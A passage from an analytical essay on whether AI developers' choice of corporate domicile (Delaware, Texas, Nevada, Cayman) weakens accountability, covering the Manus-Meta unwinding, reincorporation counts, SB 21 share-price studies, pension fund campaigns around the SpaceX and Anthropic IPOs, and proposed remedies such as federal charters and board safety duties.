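Undoing the purchase took months because the two companies had begun combining their operations. Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026) reports that Manus lost access to Meta's internal data in June, when Meta cut it off, and that the founders and earlier investors bought the company back. Manus became independent again on September 1. Some users had to back up and restore their data, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta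 acquisition unwound* (2026).

In June Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). It was still based in Singapore in October, when it raised more than $500 million in a round led by two investment firms with strong ties to China. It had also begun hiring a team to make products for Chinese users. Beijing's order, which had stopped an American company from taking control of Manus, did not require Manus to return to China.

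Observers disagree about what other founders should conclude. In The Straits Times' *What China's blocking of Manus deal means for its AI start-ups* (2026), Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group says that for Chinese companies hoping to pass as Singaporean, "this road is over." A Chinese commentary, Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, denies that the decision bans AI companies from going abroad. Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn't over. Manus may have just done it wrong* predicts that Singapore will remain attractive because it offers foreign capital and a way out of China's limited domestic market. These views are partly compatible. A Chinese company can probably still open an office in Singapore and sell to foreign customers, but selling itself to an American rival has become much riskier.

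### Could a developer escape oversight by moving offshore?

If a developer in San Francisco replaced its Delaware parent with a Cayman company and changed nothing else, it would escape very little regulation. California's and Europe's AI safety laws would still apply. US tax law would generally keep treating the new parent as American if the old shareholders owned at least 80% of it. The company could not become a foreign private issuer while Americans held most of its votes and it did most of its business in the United States.

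The developer's shareholders would lose more, because they could no longer demand board minutes under Delaware law or easily sue over a reckless release. If the developer had been a benefit corporation, its directors would also lose their statutory duty to weigh the public's interests, because the Cayman Islands have no comparable law. The developer could write its mission into its articles, but it would have to design the directors' duties and the means of enforcing them itself. Some companies have moved in the other direction. According to Mondaq, about 40% of the public companies that moved to Delaware from January 2024 came from abroad, which would be about seven companies.

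A developer that wanted to escape more than corporate law would have to move its staff or give up customers, and its researchers might refuse to move. Changing the parent company would not help a Chinese developer buy advanced American chips either. Since 2023, US export rules have depended on where a buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, so a Beijing company with a Cayman parent still counts as Chinese.

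A company can also hire in one country while moving its parent company to another. The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot AI to operate in Singapore, jobs post shows* (2026) reports that Moonshot was advertising for sales staff in Singapore in October 2026. At about the same time, Moonshot was moving its parent company to mainland China.

Besides changing its parent company, Manus moved its headquarters and most of its staff, stopped serving Chinese customers and found American investors, but China still blocked its sale to Meta. That is strong evidence that an offshore parent offers little protection from a determined government. But China was protecting its control of a valuable technology, and the published decision did not address whether Manus's agent was safe. To stop a dangerous release, a government would need similar leverage over the people involved, and it would have to act beforehand,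 because nobody can undo a release as Meta undid its purchase. The government would have less leverage if the founders had started abroad, because there would be no local company to investigate and no technology developed at home.

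## Does the choice of domicile weaken accountability?

A Cayman parent did not protect Manus from the Chinese government, and a Texas charter does not exempt SpaceX from California's safety law. Critics of the competition for incorporations worry more that founders can weaken shareholders' power by choosing a lenient state, which they argue makes the public less safe when the company builds advanced AI. There is fairly good evidence that founders can do this, but much weaker evidence that it endangers the public, partly because shareholders do not always want caution.

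### The critics' argument

Renta (2025), in *Who Will Control AI?*, comes close to making the whole argument, on behalf of Americans for Financial Reform, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. It has five steps:

1. Founders, directors and large early investors choose where a company is incorporated.
2. States compete for incorporations, so they try to please those insiders.
3. The competition leads states to reduce directors' duties and make it harder for other shareholders to sue.
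4. When an AI company makes a serious mistake, much of the harm falls on people outside the company.
5. Shareholders with strong rights would restrain reckless insiders, so everyone else is less safe when those rights shrink.

Renta asserts the last step without defending it, and most critics don't state it. Whitehead, in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*, objects to "jurisdiction-shopping" by AI companies but grants that founder control has some logic. Most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis had, on paper, met the usual criteria for good governance.

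### Do insiders really choose?

The obvious objection is that shareholders vote on a move and sometimes reject it. *The State of US Reincorporations* (Nolledo, Wenger and Wendt, for the proxy adviser Glass Lewis) reports that four proposals failed in the second half of 2025, all of them to move to Nevada. In 2026, Texas Capital Bancshares and Archer Aviation lost votes on moving to Texas.

A founder with most of the votes does not face this obstacle. Sixteen large companies left Delaware between January 2024 and June 2025, and ten of them had an owner with at least a third of the votes, according to Jetley and Mulford's *DExit*. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, moved to Texas with the written consent of its controlling shareholder, without holding a shareholder meeting. In the spring 2025 voting season, several companies with a dominant shareholder failed to persuade a majority of their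 other investors to support a move.

Investors who have a real choice seem to look at the terms as well as the state. ExxonMobil moved from New Jersey to Texas in 2026 without adopting the state's optional limits on suits and proposals, and won 71% of the votes cast. Dell adopted a 3% threshold for derivative suits along with other restrictions and won 97%, which Santistevan and colleagues attribute partly to its super-voting shares. Microsoft is the only leading American AI developer without someone in control, so the claim that insiders choose the domicile is more accurate for AI companies than for large companies in general.

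Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that advised SpaceX on its IPO, replies that investors can vote against directors or sell their shares, and that the share price will fall if enough of them sell. But other investors cannot outvote Musk at SpaceX, where he holds more than 80% of the votes. Selling is difficult for a pension fund that tracks a stock index, because it has to hold whatever the index includes. Chatman (2026), in *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance*, defends Texas's right to offer a different model but calls this the pension funds' strongest argument.

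One weakness of the index argument is that an index fund pays the market price, which is set partly by investors who are free to stay away. If SpaceX's terms make its shares less valuable, the fund should get the same discount as everyone else. That reasoning works better for a stock with a long trading history than for one in its first week. The index provider FTSE Russell changed its rules in May 2026 so that a very large company could enter its US indexes after five trading days. The New York City Comptroller's *Letter to the London Stock Exchange Group and FTSE Russell* (2026) points out that only about 4% of SpaceX's shares were going on sale and that the banks running the IPO could legally support the price during those days. Even an accurate discount compensates only people who buy the shares, not someone injured by an xAI model.

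### Cary, Winter and the race between states

William Cary, a former chairman of the SEC, began the modern debate in 1974. He accused Delaware of leading a "race for the bottom" by relaxing its corporate law to attract managers and collect franchise taxes from their companies. He wanted Congress to set minimum standards for large companies.

Ralph Winter, then a law professor at Yale, replied in 1977 that if Delaware law let managers exploit shareholders, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Raising money would then cost those companies more, and their low share prices would attract buyers who could take over and replace the managers. Managers who wanted to keep their jobs would therefore choose a state whose law investors liked. Roberta Romano supported Winter in the 1980s with evidence that share prices tended to rise when companies announced a change of domicile,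 usually to Delaware. She also argued that Delaware depends so heavily on franchise taxes that it has a strong incentive to maintain the quality of its law.

Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard accepted part of this reply in 1992. He thought competition could produce good rules where both managers and shareholders gain from them. He expected it to fail where managers could gain a lot at shareholders' expense, and where a rule affected people outside the company, since neither managers nor shareholders would choose on their behalf. A reckless AI release would combine both problems if a controlling shareholder profited from it.

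The threat of a takeover, which is central to Winter's reply, hardly exists at a company whose founder has most of the votes. No buyer can take control of SpaceX unless Musk agrees. The cost of raising money should still matter, because AI developers need so much of it. But SpaceX sold about $75 billion of stock with a 3% threshold for derivative suits and an arbitration clause in its bylaws. Investors may have demanded a discount for these terms, but if they did, it was too small to change Musk's mind, and nobody can observe what the shares would have fetched on better terms.

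Michal Barzuza, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argued in 2012 that states compete for incorporations in more than one market. Nevada attracts companies whose managers want protection from liability, while Delaware attracts those that value its courts and the confidence they give investors. On this account, Nevada can keep its law lax without leading Delaware to loosen its own. A similar forecast for the current competition, published on Oxford Law Blogs, is that Delaware will keep companies with dispersed ownership while Nevada and Texas attract those with a controlling shareholder.

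Delaware has not accepted that division. After Musk and Zuckerberg threatened to take companies elsewhere, its legislature passed SB 21, which made controlling shareholders' deals harder to challenge. The bill passed within weeks of its introduction in February 2025. MercadoLibre, a Latin American online retailer, then withdrew its plan to move to Texas. Meta also stayed in Delaware, and Zuckerberg now benefits from the new rules. This episode is the best evidence that competition lowers standards, and it shows that a founder can gain from the competition without moving. In another article on AI companies, Americans for Financial Reform places Delaware, Texas and Nevada in the same race to the bottom.

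Supporters of SB 21 deny that it lowered standards and say it corrected court decisions that had made ordinary deals slow and expensive. David Berger, a lawyer who helped design Anthropic's trust, tells Anderson (2026), in *The race for corporate America*, that having three models of corporate law is good for the law's development. Chatman asks critics to be explicit about what they want. She argues that if some terms are too harsh even for investors who knowingly accept them, regulators, exchanges and index providers should say which ones.

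### Why Andreessen Horowitz and Coinbase left

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, moved its main business from Delaware to Nevada in July 2025 and urged other companies to consider leaving too. According to Mondaq, the firm's reasons were that Delaware's courts had become less predictable and that Nevada's statutes strongly protect companies, officers and directors. Coinbase's chief legal officer, Paul Grewal, gave a similar explanation that November, saying that the Court of Chancery had been "rife with unpredictable outcomes" and that companies should not have to rely on legislators to fix them afterward.

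An honest board can plan a merger or a pay package more easily if it knows what a court will accept, and predictable law saves shareholders the cost of suits that achieve nothing. But a rule under which directors almost always win is also predictable, so it can be hard to tell whether a company wants certainty or wants its directors to win. Texas's courts have few precedents on large companies, which makes their rulings harder to predict. The state's statutes provide the certainty, mostly by limiting what shareholders can bring to court.

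Savings on tax and fees explain some moves by smaller companies. Sonoma Pharmaceuticals pays Delaware about $200,000 a year and expected to pay Nevada $650. Tripadvisor, a much larger company, paid Delaware about $250,000, which would be irrelevant to a developer worth a trillion dollars.

New technology companies are behaving differently from the famous ones. Ramp's *Tech companies are revolting against Delaware* reports that Delaware's share of new technology incorporations fell from 80% in 2021 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The figures come from the company's own data; Ramp sells corporate cards and expense software. Most of the companies that avoided Delaware incorporated in their home state, and incorporations in Nevada and Texas did not increase significantly. Founders who wanted the weakest duties would have gone to Nevada, so many of these founders seem to have been saving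 money or following a fashion.

### Why the counts of departures differ

Estimates of how many companies have left Delaware vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things. The tracker described in *Methodology* (2026), from the Corporate Governance Initiative at Southern Methodist University in Dallas, includes proposals that are pending or that shareholders rejected. The Initiative's separate index adds moves between other places for comparison. Glass Lewis counts proposals, including those that are part of a merger. Law360's *More Companies Look To Leave Delaware For Texas In 2026* (2026) covers only the Delaware-to-Texas route in one voting season.

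| Who counted | Period | What the count covers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jetley and Mulford | January 2024 to July 1, 2026 | Completed moves by public companies worth at least $250 million | 33 left Delaware, 5 arrived |
| Santistevan and colleagues | Two years to mid-2026 | Public companies that left Delaware | More than 50 |
| Mondaq | Since January 2024 | Public companies that changed domicile in any direction | About 60, of which about 30 left Delaware |
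| SMU Corporate Governance Initiative, tracker | June 2024 to April 2026 | Mainly moves to Texas and Nevada, with pending and rejected proposals | 49 |
| SMU Corporate Governance Initiative, index | Since January 2024 | Public-company moves, with selected comparison cases | 81 |
| Nolledo and colleagues | 2025 | Proposals from any state, including mergers | 55 |
| Anderson | 2025 and the first half of 2026 | Announced moves to Nevada and Texas from any state | 36, then 29 |
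| Law360 | 2026 season, to June | Proposals to move from Delaware to Texas | 17, of which 11 had passed |

Some of the differences look like mistakes. A&O Shearman counts 26 proposals to move to Texas in 2025, while Akin gives the same number for all board proposals, whatever the destination. The Texas figure is implausible because Glass Lewis found two proposals to leave Delaware for Texas in the spring season and two more in the second half of the year, according to Nolledo, Wenger and Wendt's *The State of US Reincorporation in 2025* (2025).

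Delaware's share of IPOs also depends on the definition. Santistevan and colleagues put it at nearly 70% in 2025, down from 81% the year before. Akin, which counts only large offerings, puts it at 77%. The fall may have been temporary, since Jetley and Mulford put Delaware's share of large offerings at 87% in the first half of 2026.

Only a small fraction of public companies have left Delaware by any of these counts. But the counts are a poor guide to what has happened in AI. SpaceX was private when it moved to Texas in 2024, so it doesn't belong in a count of public companies that reincorporated. The counts also can't show whether any company stayed because Delaware changed its law.

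### What studies of share prices found

Economists have mostly tested whether domicile matters by looking at what investors will pay. Robert Daines compared companies' market value with the value of their assets in the 1980s and 1990s. He reported in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere, which supported Winter and Romano. In 2004, Guhan Subramanian found the premium only among smaller companies, and it had disappeared by the late 1990s. Neither study could fully rule out that the premium existed because better companies chose Delaware.

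Research on Nevada has the same problem. Barzuza and David Smith found in 2014 that Nevada companies were more likely than others to have to correct their published accounts. This could be because lax law made managers careless, or because careless managers chose to incorporate there. Dain Donelson and Christopher Yust tried to separate these explanations by comparing companies before and after Nevada strengthened its protection for directors in 2001, and found that Nevada companies lost value and performed worse. But in 2018 Ofer Eldar found no sign that Nevada law harmed shareholders overall, and some evidence that it helped small companies with few institutional investors, for which the cost of lawsuits may outweigh the benefit. All three studies deal largely with small companies, and still only a handful of S&P 500 companies are Nevada corporations, so the findings may not apply to a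 very large AI developer.

Researchers studying the 2025 reforms have used event studies, which compare a stock's return around the date of some news with the return a statistical model would have predicted. *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform*, by Khoo and Tallarita, compares the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest American companies incorporated elsewhere in the days around February 18, 2025, the first trading day after SB 21 became public. Delaware companies did 1.4% worse than the others, after adjusting for size, profitability, debt and other differences. The paper estimates the total loss at roughly $700 billion.

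The losses were larger where insiders had more power. Each additional ten percentage points of votes held by the largest holder was associated with a further loss of 0.25%, and companies with super-voting shares did 2.3% worse than those without. This is the pattern one would expect if investors feared self-dealing. Investors reacted little or not at all to a 2024 ruling in which the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed the stricter rules that SB 21 later relaxed, so they did not seem to regard the old rules as a burden.

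Tiago Duarte-Silva and Aaron Dolgoff, economists at the consulting firm Charles River Associates, reached the opposite conclusion. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (2025), they compared Delaware companies in the S&P 500 with the rest of the index from the bill's introduction until the governor signed it on March 25. They found no difference in returns, even for companies with super-voting shares. They acknowledge that their analysis is simple and lacks the usual controls.

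Khoo and Tallarita's result deserves more weight because their sample is larger and they adjusted for differences between companies. Unrelated news over a period of more than five weeks can also hide an effect of 1% or 2%. Khoo and Tallarita's short window has its own risk, because the effect of any other news that week would be mixed with the effect of the bill. Many companies with super-voting shares are in technology, for example, so a bad few days for technology stocks could produce part of the same pattern.

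Moves to Texas have produced less evidence of harm. The SMU Corporate Governance Initiative compared ExxonMobil's stock with a weighted mix of other energy companies, more than half of it Chevron, on the day ExxonMobil announced its plan to move. The difference was 0.02%. Shane Goodwin, the initiative's director, checked the result 54 ways in *Read the Fine Print* (2026) and concluded that it refutes the idea that moving to Texas disenfranchises shareholders. ExxonMobil cited his work to its investors.

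That conclusion is too strong. The study's margin of error runs from a loss of 1.48% to a gain of 1.53%, so it could not rule out an effect as large as the one Khoo and Tallarita found in Delaware. ExxonMobil had also declined the Texas provisions that critics dislike most, so its stock price is weak evidence of what investors think of a 3% threshold.

SMU's wider study of companies that announced moves found an average gain of 0.69%. Results varied widely between companies, but the differences had little to do with the state they chose (SMU Corporate Governance Initiative). A single error can distort the results of a sample this small. The researchers first matched Sonoma Pharmaceuticals' plan to a day when its stock fell 37%, then discovered that the company had announced a discounted share sale that day. On the correct date, the stock fell only 2.6%. Correcting this one date cut the variation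 in the whole sample by nearly half (SMU Corporate Governance Initiative, *Cross-firm empirical evidence*).

### What share prices can show about public safety

None of these studies measured harm to people outside the company. Suppose a change in the law makes directors less afraid of being sued, and an AI developer responds by releasing models six months sooner with less testing. Its share price might rise, because the company would earn more while other people would bear most of the added risk. An event study would then correctly show that the change benefited shareholders.

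The fall in Delaware companies' share prices after SB 21 is equally hard to interpret. Investors probably expected controlling shareholders to take more for themselves, for example by having a company overpay for a startup they own. Such a deal would cost other investors money but wouldn't make any AI model more dangerous.

The finding about corrected accounts is more relevant to safety than the findings about value, because a company that reports its finances carelessly may also report its safety tests carelessly. But no one has tested that connection at AI companies, and the companies in the Nevada research were mostly small and in other industries.

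### The pension funds' campaign

Public pension funds have led the opposition to these changes. In March 2025, nearly 50 union and municipal funds asked Delaware's governor to reject SB 21, according to Bloomberg Law's *Delaware Corporate Overhaul Opposed by Pension Fund Coalition* (2025). He signed it that month.

On May 13, 2026, the officials responsible for New York City's, New York State's and California's largest public funds wrote to SpaceX. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost's *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO* (2026) called the company's planned terms the most favorable to management that any company of its size had brought to the American market. The three asked SpaceX to:

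- give every share one vote, or end the super-voting shares within seven years of the IPO;
- let the board remove Musk without his consent;
- appoint a majority of independent directors and separate the roles of chairman and chief executive;
- drop mandatory arbitration and the 3% threshold; and
- submit large deals with Musk's other companies to independent directors and to a vote of the other shareholders.

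SpaceX published its registration statement a week later. It contained every provision the funds had criticized (Tully, *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company*, 2026). In June, 13 state financial officers and the Council of Institutional Investors sent another letter (Comptroller of Maryland, *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 13 State Financial Officers*, 2026). The company went public the same week.

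The campaign then turned to the Anthropic and OpenAI IPOs. Kyle Seeley, who oversees New York State's dealings with the companies it invests in, said that avoiding Texas would address many of the concerns about the two companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026). Anthropic went public as a Delaware corporation, but it had its own reasons to stay because its trust and benefit status already relied on Delaware law. Its shareholders kept their access to Delaware's courts, but they have no more chance of outvoting the founders than SpaceX's shareholders do.

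Gibson Dunn dismisses much of this pressure as "political and social activism masquerading as shareholder rights." That description does not fit the letter to SpaceX very well, because the letter's demands are conventional and concern votes, courts and independent directors. None of them concerns the safety of xAI's models, which should trouble anyone who expects shareholders to protect the public.

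### Would stronger shareholders make AI safer?

On October 15, 2026, Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, urged Anthropic to delay its IPO until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. Reuters' *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO* reports that the city's funds had $7 million of their more than $325 billion invested in the company. A spokesperson told Daily Sabah that the funds' stake would automatically become much larger once Anthropic entered the Russell 3000 index. Anthropic's shares began trading five weeks after Levine's request.

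Shareholders have also recognized a danger before management acted on it. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, The Straits Times reports. For years it had resisted shareholders who raised the subject at annual meetings, and Zuckerberg's votes allowed him to ignore them. Meta was a Delaware corporation throughout, so a Texas charter played no part.

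Investors who own a little of everything also have a general reason to be cautious. Suppose an AI developer is worth $1 trillion and the rest of the stock market $60 trillion. Releasing a new model would add 10% to the developer's value but carry a 1% chance of a disaster that would wipe out the company and cut all other stocks by a fifth. On average, the developer would gain about $89 billion and other companies would lose $120 billion. A founder whose whole fortune is in the developer should want to go ahead. A pension fund that owns 5% of every company would expect to lose more than $1.5 billion, so it should want to wait.

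The example's conclusion depends on its numbers. If other companies expected to earn an extra $200 billion by using the model, the same fund would want the release sooner. The fund would also count a disaster only to the extent that it damaged share prices, so thousands of deaths in a country with few listed companies might hardly affect its decision. A fund manager who earns a bonus for beating a rival this year also has little reason to think about a small chance of catastrophe.

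Many investors press AI developers to move quickly. In November 2023, OpenAI's investors wanted Sam Altman reinstated, whatever the board's reasons for removing him. In banking, Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz found that banks whose boards were friendlier to shareholders did worse in the 2007–2008 crisis than other banks. One explanation is that shareholders had wanted the risks because they would keep the profits if the bets succeeded, while creditors and taxpayers would share the losses if they failed. Similarly, AI developers' shareholders stand to profit from risks whose losses the public would share.

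Even shareholders who care about safety may not be able to act on that concern. *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review's survey of legal developments, discusses this problem as "amoral drift," an idea from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. A shareholder might give up some profit to prevent a disaster. But if a buyer who cares only about profit offers a high price for the company, the shareholder may still sell, because her few shares will not decide the outcome. If enough shareholders reason this way, the company ends up with an owner most of them would not have chosen. According to the chapter, OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures are probably not well suited to ensuring safety either.

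Founders who do not have to answer to shareholders can use that freedom to act more responsibly or less. Anthropic's founders delayed Claude Mythos for several months in 2026, which investors with more power might have resisted. Zuckerberg used similar freedom to put off dealing with harm to children. As Fried and Reiter argue, the same is true of people appointed to guard a company's mission. Gibson Dunn defends Texas law because it lets managers "innovate free from non-economic pressures." A founder could use that freedom to run another month of safety tests, or to refuse a request for those tests by treating it as a non-economic pressure.

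So the fifth step in the critics' argument is only sometimes true. Stronger shareholders would probably reduce self-dealing, and if they could inspect records and sue, they would make it harder to hide a dangerous test result. But they would not necessarily object to a dangerous release that everyone knew about if it promised large profits.

### Federal charters

A federal charter would end competition between states for the companies it covered. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed one in 2018 for companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Her bill would have required directors to consider everyone the company affects and let employees elect at least 40% of the board. Congress never passed it. A similar law today would cover both SpaceX, which is incorporated in Texas, and Anthropic, which is incorporated in Delaware, and neither could escape it by reincorporating in another state.

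The main objection to a federal corporate code follows from Romano's defense of state competition. If Delaware adopts a bad rule, companies can leave and legislators notice, but a bad federal rule would apply to every company until Congress changed it. Federal rules might also fail to satisfy critics of Texas. The SEC decided in 2025 to let companies with mandatory arbitration go public, and it has proposed abolishing the federal rule on shareholder proposals. A federal code written under the same influences might let companies in every state adopt SpaceX's terms. Cary's narrower idea of federal minimum standards would reduce this danger by leaving states free to be stricter, but Congress would still have to act.

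### Stock exchanges and indexes

Exchanges could refuse to list a company with permanent super-voting shares or a 3% threshold, whatever its domicile. *Investor Brief*, published by Open MIC, a nonprofit that works with shareholders in technology companies, argues against unequal voting at AI companies in particular. The New York Stock Exchange refused to list most companies with unequal voting rights for decades, until competition from other exchanges led it to relent in the 1980s. The SEC then tried to impose a common rule on the exchanges, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 1990 because Congress had not given the agency that power over corporate governance.

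Index providers face the same temptation. In 2026, Nasdaq and FTSE Russell made it easier for very large companies to enter their indexes quickly. The New York City Comptroller's letter calls this a race to the bottom and notes that FTSE Russell's consultation named SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic as expected listings. On June 4, S&P Dow Jones Indices instead kept its requirements on profits, trading history and the proportion of shares available to the public. Its decision shows that a provider can resist, although none of those requirements concerns voting rights or access to courts.

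Listing standards could restore much of what SpaceX's public investors gave up. They would not apply to a private developer such as OpenAI, and they would protect the public only to the extent that shareholders chose to protect it.

### Safety duties

Corporate law could address safety more directly. Fan and Nguyen, two legal scholars, propose requiring AI startups to have a board committee on AI safety. OpenAI's safety committee has delayed releases, but it may not have heard the warnings that came before the Hugging Face attack. To be useful, such a law would therefore have to give the committee its own staff and require employees to report failed tests to it directly.

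If only one state adopted this remedy as corporate law, companies could avoid it by incorporating elsewhere. A committee requirement in Delaware's statute would bind Anthropic and OpenAI but not SpaceX, and it would give future founders another reason to incorporate in Texas.

Legislators could also make directors owe a duty to the public and let injured people sue to enforce it. The people most at risk from a reckless release would no longer depend on shareholders. But a single accident could produce millions of plaintiffs, and directors who feared ruin might block useful models along with dangerous ones. Letting only an attorney general enforce the duty would avoid many of these suits. It would also allow a court to stop a release before anyone was hurt, if the attorney general learned of the danger in time.

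If California imposed such a duty on the directors of a Texas corporation, the company would probably challenge it by arguing, as Examen did in *VantagePoint*, that only its state of domicile can regulate its directors' duties. California could avoid most of that dispute by regulating the release of models instead. It could, for example, forbid any developer above SB 53's computing threshold to offer a model in California until outside testers had confirmed that the model's safeguards against biological weapons worked. The rule would apply to both xAI and Anthropic, and neither could escape it by changing its charter.
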